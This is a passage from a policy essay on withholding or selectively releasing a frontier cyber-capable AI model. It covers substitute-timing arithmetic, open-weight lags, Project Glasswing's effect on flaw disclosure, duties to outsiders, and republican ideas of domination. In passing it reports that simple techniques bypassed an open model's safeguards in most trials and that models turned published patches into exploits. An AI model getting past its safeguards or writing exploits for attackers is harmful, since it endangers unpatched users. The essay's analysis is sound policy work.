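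| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic adversaries | close to 0 | close to 0 | nearly 100% |

If the capability is equally useful to everyone, release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries. A government that cites only hostile states and organised crime therefore has a weak case for withholding the model, at least at these rates. The case is stronger when opportunistic attackers are included, because release gives them nearly the full capability.

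Suppose that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in the hands of sophisticated adversaries. Counting only those two groups, release has a net benefit of 0.11 units (0.50 minus 0.39). But opportunistic attackers would gain a full unit, so release does more harm than good if a unit causes more than about a ninth as much harm in their hands as in those of sophisticated adversaries. There is some evidence that they would use it. Anthropic's records of misuse suggest that AI has let low-skilled attackers work at the level of far more capable ones, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These records cover only misuse of Anthropic's own models, which the most capable attackers may avoid because Anthropic can see such misuse.

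Sophisticated adversaries can still be decisive if they gain enough more from the capability than defenders do, which at the baseline rates means about 1.3 times as much. This is a realistic possibility in cybersecurity. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an unreliable tool fails, but a hospital cannot risk such a tool breaking its patient records.

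The other main argument for withholding is that publishing weights is irreversible, and users can then strip out the safeguards. Commey counts this as a one-off expected loss that the benefits of release must outweigh. Suppose adversaries already have a substitute and publishing the weights would cause an expected irreversible loss of $100 million. At the paper's discount rate, release would be worthwhile only if its net benefits exceeded $35 million a year.

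This argument applies much less to hosted models, which run on the developer's machines, since the developer can withdraw access. A government that denies citizens even hosted access needs another reason, which would usually be that opportunistic attackers could get past the safeguards and do serious damage before anyone stopped them.

### Assumptions behind the model

Commey's result about access time does not show that release is better. It identifies who gains an advantage from delay, and the choice of policy also depends on how much harm or good each group does. The model makes several simplifying assumptions:

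- A group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month stays the same however long it has been looking.
- Groups find substitutes independently of one another.
- A substitute is either adequate or useless, with nothing in between.
- Release gives everyone a usable capability immediately, unless the analyst adds a delay.
- The developer keeps to the policy it announced.

Access is rarely all or nothing. A model may be able to find a flaw in a program but not carry out a whole attack, so an official should specify the task before asking whether a substitute exists.

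Commey also used a fuller version of the model to compare four policies: lasting controlled access, a defender-first window followed by release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with very few restrictions. Over 2,048 combinations of assumed values, open weights with safeguards did best in 44%, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with very few restrictions in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of values, controlled access did best in 32%.

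Controlled access won more often when there was more opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5% of the combinations with the least to 38% of those with the most. The speed of sophisticated adversaries mattered less. Controlled access won 25% of the combinations in which they were slowest and 13% of those in which they were fastest. Default safeguards may be worth having even if experts can remove them, because they deter people who don't know how.

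### How long a head start needs to be

A defender-first window gives the selected defenders a real head start only if they finish deploying protections before adversaries find a substitute for the model and before its public release. Early access alone isn't enough, because a patch protects nobody until people install it.

Let μ be the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection and τ the length of the window in years. With λ now standing for the adversaries' rate, the probability of success is

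μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat adversaries if the window never closes, and the part in brackets reduces that chance to account for the window closing. This example uses an assumed average deployment time of three months, so μ is 4. Commey's baseline of 2.5 implies nearly five months. The adversaries' rate stays at 0.95.

| Average deployment time | 30-day window | 90-day window | Window with no end |
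|---|---|---|---|
| Three months (assumed) | 27% | 57% | 81% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's baseline) | 18% | 42% | 72% |

Under the three-month assumption, a 30-day window fails nearly three times out of four. Longer windows help, but even an endless one fails 19% of the time because adversaries are faster than defenders. Speeding up deployment may help more. If defenders took one month on average, a 30-day window would succeed 61% of the time, a slightly better result than tripling the window's length would give. A government that wants a short window should pay attention to who will write, test and install the patches.

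The percentages are for one typical deployment and don't measure how much of a country's software the selected defenders look after. A bank could repair all its software in time while thousands of clinics remain exposed.

Publishing a security fix can also put users at risk until they receive it. In Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, an open model, GLM-5.3, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Measuring defenders' progress by the number of fixes they have written would therefore overstate a window's success.

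Z.ai tried a short window with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would give selected security partners access to the model and hold back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If deployment takes three months on average, two weeks would be long enough in only about 14% of cases. The partners may well have worked faster than that average, but two weeks is very little time to find flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes.

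### How far behind open models are

No one has measured how long each group takes to find a substitute. The closest evidence is the open-weight lag, the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability. The lag varies with the capability measured and the test used.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), using 70 short hacking tasks and attacks on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared combined scores from several cyber benchmarks. Two other comparisons looked beyond cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated open models'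 lag on tasks that take people many hours, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Capability | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | About 4 months | AISI, July |
| Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI, July |
| Cybersecurity, combined score | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October |
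| Long tasks in general | About 4.4 months | Mozilla, September |
| General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo | Raschka, December |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed for a time. The October figure doesn't necessarily mean that the gap widened again, because Epoch used different tests. The lag can also differ within a single model, depending on what is tested. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), matched that June release to a closed model from February on cybersecurity but to one from the previous December overall.

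The comparison for biology is older. Zhang cites OpenAI's tests from August 2025, in which the company's open model scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. Leading Chinese open models did about as well. These results are too old to establish what substitutes exist for the biology capabilities that developers restrict now, so a government that cites the danger of such a capability to justify a restriction should commission a new comparison.

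The restriction on Mythos Preview is an example of such a lag. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, that models with similar abilities had arrived about five months after the company announced Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a free rival as dangerous, but Epoch also scores the two models fairly close together, at 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models had reached 171 by October, but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

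GLM-5.3 is an adequate substitute for an attacker who wants a single working exploit, but at best an unreliable one for an attacker who wants a model to run a long operation unaided. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

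These lags differ from the λ in Commey's model because a group can steal a model or buy access to it before any open version appears, or may be unable to run the open version when it does. The developer of Kimi K3, for example, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Cost is less of an obstacle for people who can pay someone else to host a model. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable.

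Still, the lags suggest that a sophisticated adversary seeking a cyber capability waits less than 13 months on average. If the average is nearer six months, the rate is about 2 per year, and a release after one year adds only 14% of full usefulness for that group. The calculation also assumes that groups find substitutes independently. That assumption fails when a comparable AI model is openly released, because a spy agency, a teenager and a clinic can all download the same file on the same day. Opportunistic attackers then have a substitute too, which removes much of the remaining case for withholding the restricted model.

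### What attackers were using in November 2026

In September the expected wave of cyberattacks had not yet appeared. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC was describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

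The agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models through the steps of an attack. Security teams first built them to test their own defences. The NCSC said attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission. Open models and resold access are both substitutes in Commey's sense. Resold access in particular weakens identity checks, because the person using the model may not be the person the developer approved.

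The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the most widely discussed framework, so attackers with very different resources now use the same tools. This makes it hard to assume that less capable attackers will lack a substitute for long. However, the incidents do not show how quickly either group obtained its models, or how many attackers gave up because they could not get a better one.

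According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, which AI let them find faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. A forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. The activity was also easy to detect, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of it. Some defenders may therefore lose less than they fear when they cannot use a frontier model, provided they can manage that ordinary practice.

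The restricted models have meanwhile moved further ahead. On 1 December the NCSC announced *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built. The network contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The cyber lags measured in July and October predate this result, and open models may need several months to match it. During those months a restriction could delay nearly every attacker. A government that imposed one would have good reason to set a date to check whether it still did, and to check sooner if a strong open model came out.

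## Checking whether the people left out are protected

A restriction that slows attackers also leaves a small clinic without the tool. Supporters usually reply that someone else will use it on the clinic's behalf. Few people mind not owning a fire engine, because the fire brigade comes to every street, but they would mind if it served only its own members.

### The trustee argument

In law, a trustee controls property but must use it for another person, the beneficiary, and account to that person for it. John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) similarly describes the power to make laws as a trust that the people can take back if legislators betray it.

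Applied to AI, the argument is that the clinic wants its records to be safe, no matter who protects them. Giving everyone the capability would also give it to people who want to steal the records. So if a few skilled defenders are required to protect the clinic, and can do so at least as well as it could protect itself, the clinic loses little by going without.

It is important that those with access be required to protect the people left out. A software company that repairs its products to keep its customers is acting out of self-interest, and a clinic that uses those products benefits only while its interests match the company's. Those interests may diverge if, for example, the clinic still runs an old version that the company no longer sells.

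Even a perfect trustee would satisfy only the claim to self-protection. Making people's software safer does not satisfy their claims to free inquiry, fair opportunity or equal political influence.

Much of the argument can be tested against facts:

| Question | What would support the argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose systems do the holders work on? | Software that outsiders also use | Only the holders' own networks |
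| What do the terms require? | Repairs and warnings for outsiders, by a deadline | Nothing beyond permission to help |
| Do repairs arrive in time? | Outsiders install them before attackers strike | Flaws pile up, or users never install the fixes |
| What happens to attacks? | Outsiders suffer fewer than they otherwise would | Attacks continue as before, or shift to outsiders |
| Who can check? | Independent researchers and the outsiders themselves | Only the holders and the developer |

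### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched its programme for defenders on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation and nine technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not publish their names. IBM announced in May that it had joined the programme.

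Partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

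The announcement contains few duties towards outsiders. Partners would share information with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work, but in October it moved the members into Specialized Access, the top tier of its own verification programme.

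Anthropic left out far more people than it let in. Most small firms and the independent researchers who hunt for flaws in return for rewards got no access to the model. Chinese and Russian companies could not join at any stage, because Anthropic's existing terms barred them from all its models. Britain was the only foreign country with access in April, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald. Germany's cybersecurity agency had no access, and the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without agreeing on how to share the model. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that several Indian payment companies were asking to test their own systems with the model.

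On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of their software could be catastrophic, and that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

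By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Finding flaws is only part of a trustee's job, though, and repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that the software's maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and some repairs probably went uncounted. Still, several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

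### Did the software become safer?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used public records to study what happened next. The data cover all 176,384 software flaws published in the main international register between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database. The records show whose products each flaw affects and often who found it. Two catalogues of known attacks show whether anyone exploited the flaw and when the public learned of the exploitation.

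Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in disclosures among firms without access from the change among firms with it. It assumes that, without access, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate. Chinese firms are a useful comparison because none could gain access at any point. Adding Russian firms made no difference, since the nine in the sample had only ten flaws between them. A second comparison, with 26 large non-Chinese firms such as Oracle and Intel, mostly ends in May because some of them may have joined the programme in June.

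| Outcome | Comparison group | Result for Glasswing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month |
| Flaws disclosed | Large non-Chinese firms | Up about 40% |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | About two and a half times as many |
| Speed of repair | Other non-Chinese vendors | No slower |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | Chinese firms | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% |
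| Number of flaws exploited | Large non-Chinese firms | No clear change |

The 40% rise is less statistically certain than the 120% rise. It covers only the first two months, when the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller (roughly 27% in the first and 68% in the second), which helps reconcile the two figures. The group of 26 also includes Cloudflare, which was already using Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update. If others in the group also had it, the comparison understates the effect.

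The extra disclosures seem to be new discoveries. The typical time between registering a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not clearing out old reports. The number of flaws found by each firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. Flaws that require an understanding of how the software is supposed to behave rose about as much as those that make a program crash, so the model was not finding only the crash errors, which are the easiest for AI to find.

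Mosk measured repair times using flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys discoveries from researchers and passes them to the software's makers. Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the data cover only flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed. Glasswing firms published about 470 extra flaws a month, while the partners had found over 10,000 serious ones in the first month or so, and there may be a long queue of others that don't appear in any public record.

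### Fewer attacks per flaw

The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number of exploited flaws hardly changed, so the lower share doesn't show that attacks fell. Before the launch, 13 firms each disclosed 29 flaws a month, or about 380 in total. Attackers exploited roughly 6.5 of these within three months, or 1.7%. If each firm discloses 65 flaws a month and attackers still exploit 6.5 of the total, the share falls to 0.8% without any fall in attacks.

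This is still moderately good news. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, but they do not seem to have used the additional flaws. Once the firms repair a flaw, nobody can use it against customers who install the fix. Any fall in attacks that exploit flaws before they become public would probably take time to appear, because attackers had prepared most of the attacks seen in those months before the launch took place.

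However, the evidence is thin. In the study's main period, attackers exploited eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, against 59 of the Glasswing firms'. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established", and says the counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, published exploit code also kept pace with disclosures, so people who update slowly now face a greater risk if attackers start to use it.

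Outside researchers may have spread some of the benefit to companies without Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had each found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. They were as likely as before to be active in any given month. Companies without Mythos therefore seem to have received more attention from people who also lacked it. But part of the shift may have begun before the launch, and the study does not measure what these researchers earned, so the programme may have left some of them working for smaller rewards.

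### What the study leaves open

Anthropic chose firms whose software many people use, and their large security teams may get more out of a powerful model than a small company would. The results therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if a town council had the model. Chinese firms also differ from the Glasswing firms in size, and they disclose flaws under stricter rules. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened those rules around the launch, and found no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. But Chinese firms had capable models of their own, so the study estimates the effect of Mythos beyond that of other AI tools.

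The largest gap for the trustee argument is that Mosk could see when a company issued a fix but not whether anyone installed it. A hospital that cannot switch off a machine to update it remains exposed, however quickly the manufacturer worked. Cloud services are an exception, because the provider installs the fix on its own computers for its customers.

Together, the findings suggest that Glasswing firms removed many flaws from software that outsiders use, but they do not yet show that outsiders suffered fewer attacks. They also cannot establish whether the firms were chosen fairly, because even a programme that protected everyone could give a few companies an advantage over their competitors.

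### Which firms get the benefit

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners, while rivals such as Fortinet and SentinelOne were not. A customer of both CrowdStrike and Fortinet might be safer overall but still have reason to move all its business to CrowdStrike, which has the better model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and observed that selective access lets the developers limit dangerous capabilities while making money from them.

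The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that tiers tend to help large, well-known firms whether a company or a regulator runs them. Such firms can afford the lawyers and lobbyists that approval requires, while start-ups put off research to deal with the paperwork. The institute would prefer the market to decide who gets the best tools. It says that if a bank and an attacker had the same model, the bank would have the advantage because it can search its own source code and fix the flaws it finds.

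That is a good argument for banks and software companies, but a weaker one for the clinic, which rarely has the source code of the programs it buys and must wait for their makers to fix them. Opening the model to everyone would help the clinic mainly by helping those makers, and would also give the model to opportunistic attackers.

Anthropic started small because it lacked strong enough safeguards and because the organisations asking for access differed in how safely they could handle such a model. The danger of losing control of access was real, since within weeks Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised users had got into a version of Mythos. A repair to widely used software also protects far more people than a repair to one firm's network. But a selection rule based on how many people an attack could affect will nearly always favour big suppliers. An attack on a company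 that makes appointment software for 500 clinics would never affect close to 100 million people, even if those clinics depend on it completely.

OpenAI's programme was opening to thousands of defenders by April, which showed that wider access was possible, at least with a weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber was less capable than Mythos at finding flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

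Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, support giving defenders early access but find five gaps in how the two companies did it:

- Many defenders lack the staff and money to turn access into better security.
- Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved than technology companies, and developers cannot see the classified intelligence that would show them where the threats are.
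- The programmes concentrate on finding flaws, while hospitals and utilities need help with repairs and with other protections when they cannot stop to install one.
- Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so defenders with large networks may be unable to afford it.
- A model that only selected defenders have is an attractive thing to steal, and each partner is another place to steal it from.

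They want the American government to negotiate access for priority users and to pay for tools that suggest other precautions when patching is impossible. This would bring the programmes closer to a real trusteeship, because someone would have the job of checking that protection reached the clinic. It would also give the government more influence over who gets access, and the government's priorities might differ from the clinic's.

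Anthropic has since filled some of the gaps. In August it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software, and bug bounty hunters and volunteer maintainers can now apply for its lowest tier. OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays researchers to get flaws in open-source software fixed and gives them a security tool for the work. More than 30 projects have joined, including the programming language Python. OpenUK, a British open-source organisation, points out that the programme is small compared with OpenAI's commercial ones.

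The rules for approved firms can still make it harder to protect people without access. Under Anthropic's October terms, an approved organisation may use the model to protect its own code, products and infrastructure, but needs separate approval to work for customers. A security firm that looks after a hundred clinics must therefore apply again before using the model for them. Anthropic accepts such applications when the firm's own staff run the model and the clinics receive only the finished work. The extra check reduces the risk of misuse, but it makes helping others harder than helping oneself, when a trust should make it easier.

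### What is owed to people abroad

A flaw in a common operating system endangers a pharmacist in Jakarta as much as one in Ohio. The Miami Herald noted that many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies run software in which Mythos found flaws. Nobody asked people in Indonesia or China about Project Glasswing. Americans weren't asked either, since a company designed it, but they can at least elect a legislature with power over that company.

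In June, an American order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. The European Commission objected that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The EU then had to negotiate with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access on its own (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). A European Parliament committee questioned Anthropic in July (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*), but it had no power to change an American decision.

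One view is that a government owes protection only to its own citizens, who pay its taxes and must obey its laws. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a moderate version in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), arguing that people can demand equal treatment only from others in the same state. Nagel's view would let a government put its own hospitals first when help is scarce, but not ignore foreigners, since he also accepted basic humanitarian duties to everyone. His view is less useful to a company that has no citizens and sells its products around the world.

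Another view is that everyone a decision affects counts equally. Robert Goodin concluded in a 2007 article, "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives", that this would mean giving almost everyone a vote on almost everything. No developer could hold such a vote before releasing a model, but it could give equal weight to people's safety, wherever they live, when it chooses partners. Anthropic's test of how many people an attack could affect does this in principle. Equal concern for Chinese citizens is a reason to share the repairs, but it doesn't require giving the model to a Chinese company, whose government might demand access.

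A third, less demanding answer is that whatever else we owe outsiders, we must not make them worse off. Thomas Pogge used a similar duty in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) to argue that rich countries wrong the poor by upholding rules that harm them. But it is hard to decide what outsiders should be worse off than. Compared with a world in which nobody has Mythos, a company in Nairobi gains from better-tested software, but it may also face attackers who study each new fix and strike before the company can install it. If everyone had Mythos, the company would have the tool too, but it would face many attacks that it now escapes. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months, so the fairest comparison may be with a world in which the danger arrived slightly later and nobody had prepared for it.

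The duty not to make outsiders worse off is the best minimum, because people who reject equal concern for foreigners can usually accept it. Under this duty, partners should release fixes to customers in every country at the same time, and a government with the model should not keep secret any flaws that leave foreign hospitals open to attack. It also means warning foreign companies about dangerous flaws in their products, even if those companies are not allowed to use the model.

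Warning a manufacturer about a flaw can also create risks. Criminals often hijack Chinese-made routers and cameras, whose owners may live anywhere, and use them in large networks. But Chinese law requires a manufacturer to report a flaw to a government ministry within two days, which may be well before a fix exists. If an American partner found a flaw in one of these routers, warning the maker might tip off a foreign intelligence service, while keeping quiet might leave every owner exposed. The partner could lower the risk by telling owners at the same time how to protect the device, for instance by switching off remote access.

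## Testing for domination

Suppose a government keeps a powerful AI to itself, uses it to protect every clinic in the country, and never abuses it. Some philosophers think its citizens would still have lost some of their freedom if only the government's good intentions prevented abuse.

### The kindly master

For republicans, freedom means that nobody has an unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. They call this non-domination. (The name "republican" refers to the Roman republic, not to the American party.) Many liberals instead believe that freedom means non-interference. Republicans usually illustrate the difference with a slave whose kind master gives no orders and lets him spend each day as he pleases. If freedom means non-interference, this slave is free, because nobody stops him from doing anything. Republicans think he is unfree because he does everything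 by permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow.

The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of this view. His *Freedom as Antipower* (1996) defines domination as the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that another person could make.

The capacity has to be ready for use, so a ministry that owns a powerful model but has not realised what it could do to people with it does not yet dominate them. "With impunity and at will" means that the powerful party needs nobody's agreement and faces no penalty. A master who merely happens to be gentle still has this power, though he has slightly less of it if he accepts a code of honour and others can rebuke him for breaking it.

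It also matters which choices are exposed to interference. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) reserves the most serious complaint for power over basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. These are choices that matter for living well in a particular society and that everyone can exercise at the same time. Lacking an AI that someone else has is therefore not domination in itself. If only the weather service has an excellent forecasting model, people may reasonably want the forecasts, but the service can't use the model to stop them from speaking or moving house. A police force with a model that can read everyone's messages is much more worrying.

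Someone can also interfere with you without dominating you. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. The friend interferes by keeping the key, but on the man's own terms. A restriction on AI could likewise interfere without dominating if the people it affects really controlled the body that imposed it.

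Pettit lists technical advantage and access to information among the sources of power, along with physical strength, money and political authority. People usually know who has power over them because these resources are easy to notice, except when the power works through covert manipulation. A secret AI could give a government this less visible kind of power, and people who did not know about the AI would have no reason to demand a check on it.

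### Neighbours and governments

Pettit calls domination by private people *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. The state reduces dominium by enforcing laws, so that a husband can't beat his wife with impunity. But a state strong enough to do this could dominate everyone, and Pettit holds that the citizens together have to prevent that.

AI can increase domination by private parties or by the state. Suppose a model can unlock any phone. If everyone has it, people are at the mercy of violent former partners, suspicious employers and strangers with a grudge. If only the police have it, those dangers shrink, but everyone is at the mercy of the police.

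Universal access to powerful AI might prevent domination between neighbours who know each other. Pettit observes that when two people have power over each other, neither dominates, because each can retaliate if the other interferes. This deterrent fails when victims can't tell who attacked them, as often happens with computer intrusions, or when the attacker has little to lose. For example, being able to break into a teenager's laptop wouldn't help a hospital deter the teenager from attacking its systems.

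The police could use the model under warrant, with every use recorded and a court able to punish abuse. That might leave people safer from both their neighbours and the state. Without such checks, the public would be trading domination by many weak neighbours for domination by one powerful state. Republican theory has no formula for comparing the two, but domination by the state is often worse because it reaches everyone and is hard to escape by moving.

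### A tax authority with a better AI

A tax authority is a good test case because nearly everyone agrees that it needs some power. It could have an AI that has processed every tax return, bank record and court ruling in the country and is far better at tax law than any adviser a taxpayer can hire. The law would be unchanged, and taxpayers could still appeal.

Tax law is so complicated that many honest returns contain something to argue about. Suppose the system finds a weak argument that a café owner owes another $3,000. An appeal would cost her $4,000 in fees that she can't recover, so she would lose less by paying even if she were certain to win. The authority could make a similar claim against anyone it chose. Like the kind master who never gave an order, officials dominate the café owner if they could do this at will and without penalty, even if they never do.

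Pettit suggests three remedies for domination: protecting the weaker party, regulating how the stronger party uses its resources, and giving the weaker party new resources.

| Remedy | What it could mean for the tax authority | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weaker | Time limits on reopening old returns, and a duty on the authority to prove that tax is owed | Judges can't follow the system's arguments and defer to it |
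| Regulate the stronger | Published grounds for choosing whom to investigate, and a log of every search | Nobody independent has the skill to check the log |
| Empower the weaker | A free AI adviser for taxpayers that is as good at tax law as the authority's | Dishonest taxpayers use it too |

Empowerment would help the café owner most. If a free adviser cut the cost of her appeal to $200, appealing would be worthwhile whenever her chance of winning was above about 7%. Weak claims would then stop being profitable for the authority. Someone independent would need to run the adviser, though, because taxpayers could hardly trust an adviser that reported to the tax inspector.

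Taxpayers don't need everything the authority has. Pettit warns that giving the weak power over the strong would only reverse the domination. The authority can keep its fraud detector secret from cheats while taxpayers get equal help with the law. Pettit also cautions that some protective institutions may backfire and that only evidence can show which combination works. A government could try the free adviser in one region first and see whether appeals there succeed more often or just increase in number.

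### Who controls the authority

Even a well-regulated authority might dominate people if the government could change the regulations whenever it liked. Pettit's later work therefore requires citizens to share control of the state. He describes three powers that they need to limit:

- Corralling power keeps people in the country against their will. The authority would have some of it if it could invent a tax debt for anyone who tried to emigrate and hold them until they paid.
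- Discriminatory power lets officials treat similar people differently. They might use the system to search for errors in the returns of journalists they dislike.
- Discretionary power lets a government impose whatever general laws it wants, regardless of what citizens think. A finance ministry might use the AI to write a tax code so intricate that legislators could not tell who would pay more.

A right to leave limits the first power, and general, stable laws with independent courts limit the second. Voting and public scrutiny of appointments help limit the third, but Pettit also wants individuals and groups to be able to contest decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. Contesting decisions is harder when one side has a much better AI. A newspaper that suspects the authority of targeting its reporters can ask for the records, but it may need an equally capable model to find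 evidence of it there.

Even under popular control, the state can make a decision that someone hates. Pettit's example is a person who learns that the state will build a prison near their home. His "tough-luck test" is whether they have good reason to think that the decision was just bad luck and did not depend on officials being hostile or indifferent to them. A decision can pass the test despite some hostility if the proper procedure would have led to the same result without it.

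With an AI, outsiders could sometimes check this. Suppose a journalist suspects that an official told the system to investigate her. If the authority keeps the exact version of the model and the data it used, an auditor can run the selection again without the official's instruction. If the system still selects her, the investigation was probably tough luck, unless the system itself was biased against people like her. If the authority keeps no record, no one can find out whether the official singled her out.

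### Looking the inspector in the eye

*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) uses the "eyeball test" to judge how much protection against domination is enough. People have enough protection if, by the most demanding standards of their own society, they can look others in the eye without having any reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

To apply the test, we can ask what a sensible accountant would advise a café owner who planned to criticise the tax minister in the local paper. If the accountant would tell her to wait until her tax return had been approved, the authority fails. This is more revealing than a survey of taxpayers' feelings, which would not settle the matter because the test concerns reasons. How much people fear an inspector depends partly on their temperament, and a café owner may be deferential only because she wants the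 inspector to become a regular customer.

Freedom from domination doesn't require absolute safety. Pettit accepts that people can relate as equals even if others could impose trivial penalties on them, and that social pressure sometimes restrains the powerful well enough without a law. A rude letter from the tax office is tolerable, unlike an unexplained investigation that could close the café.

The eyeball test is vague, and people with different politics may disagree about what counts as a good reason for fear. It is most useful for noticing problems that formal rights hide. The café owner has a right of appeal, but if an appeal would cost more than it could save her, she still has a reason to keep the inspector happy.

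### Whether effective rules are enough

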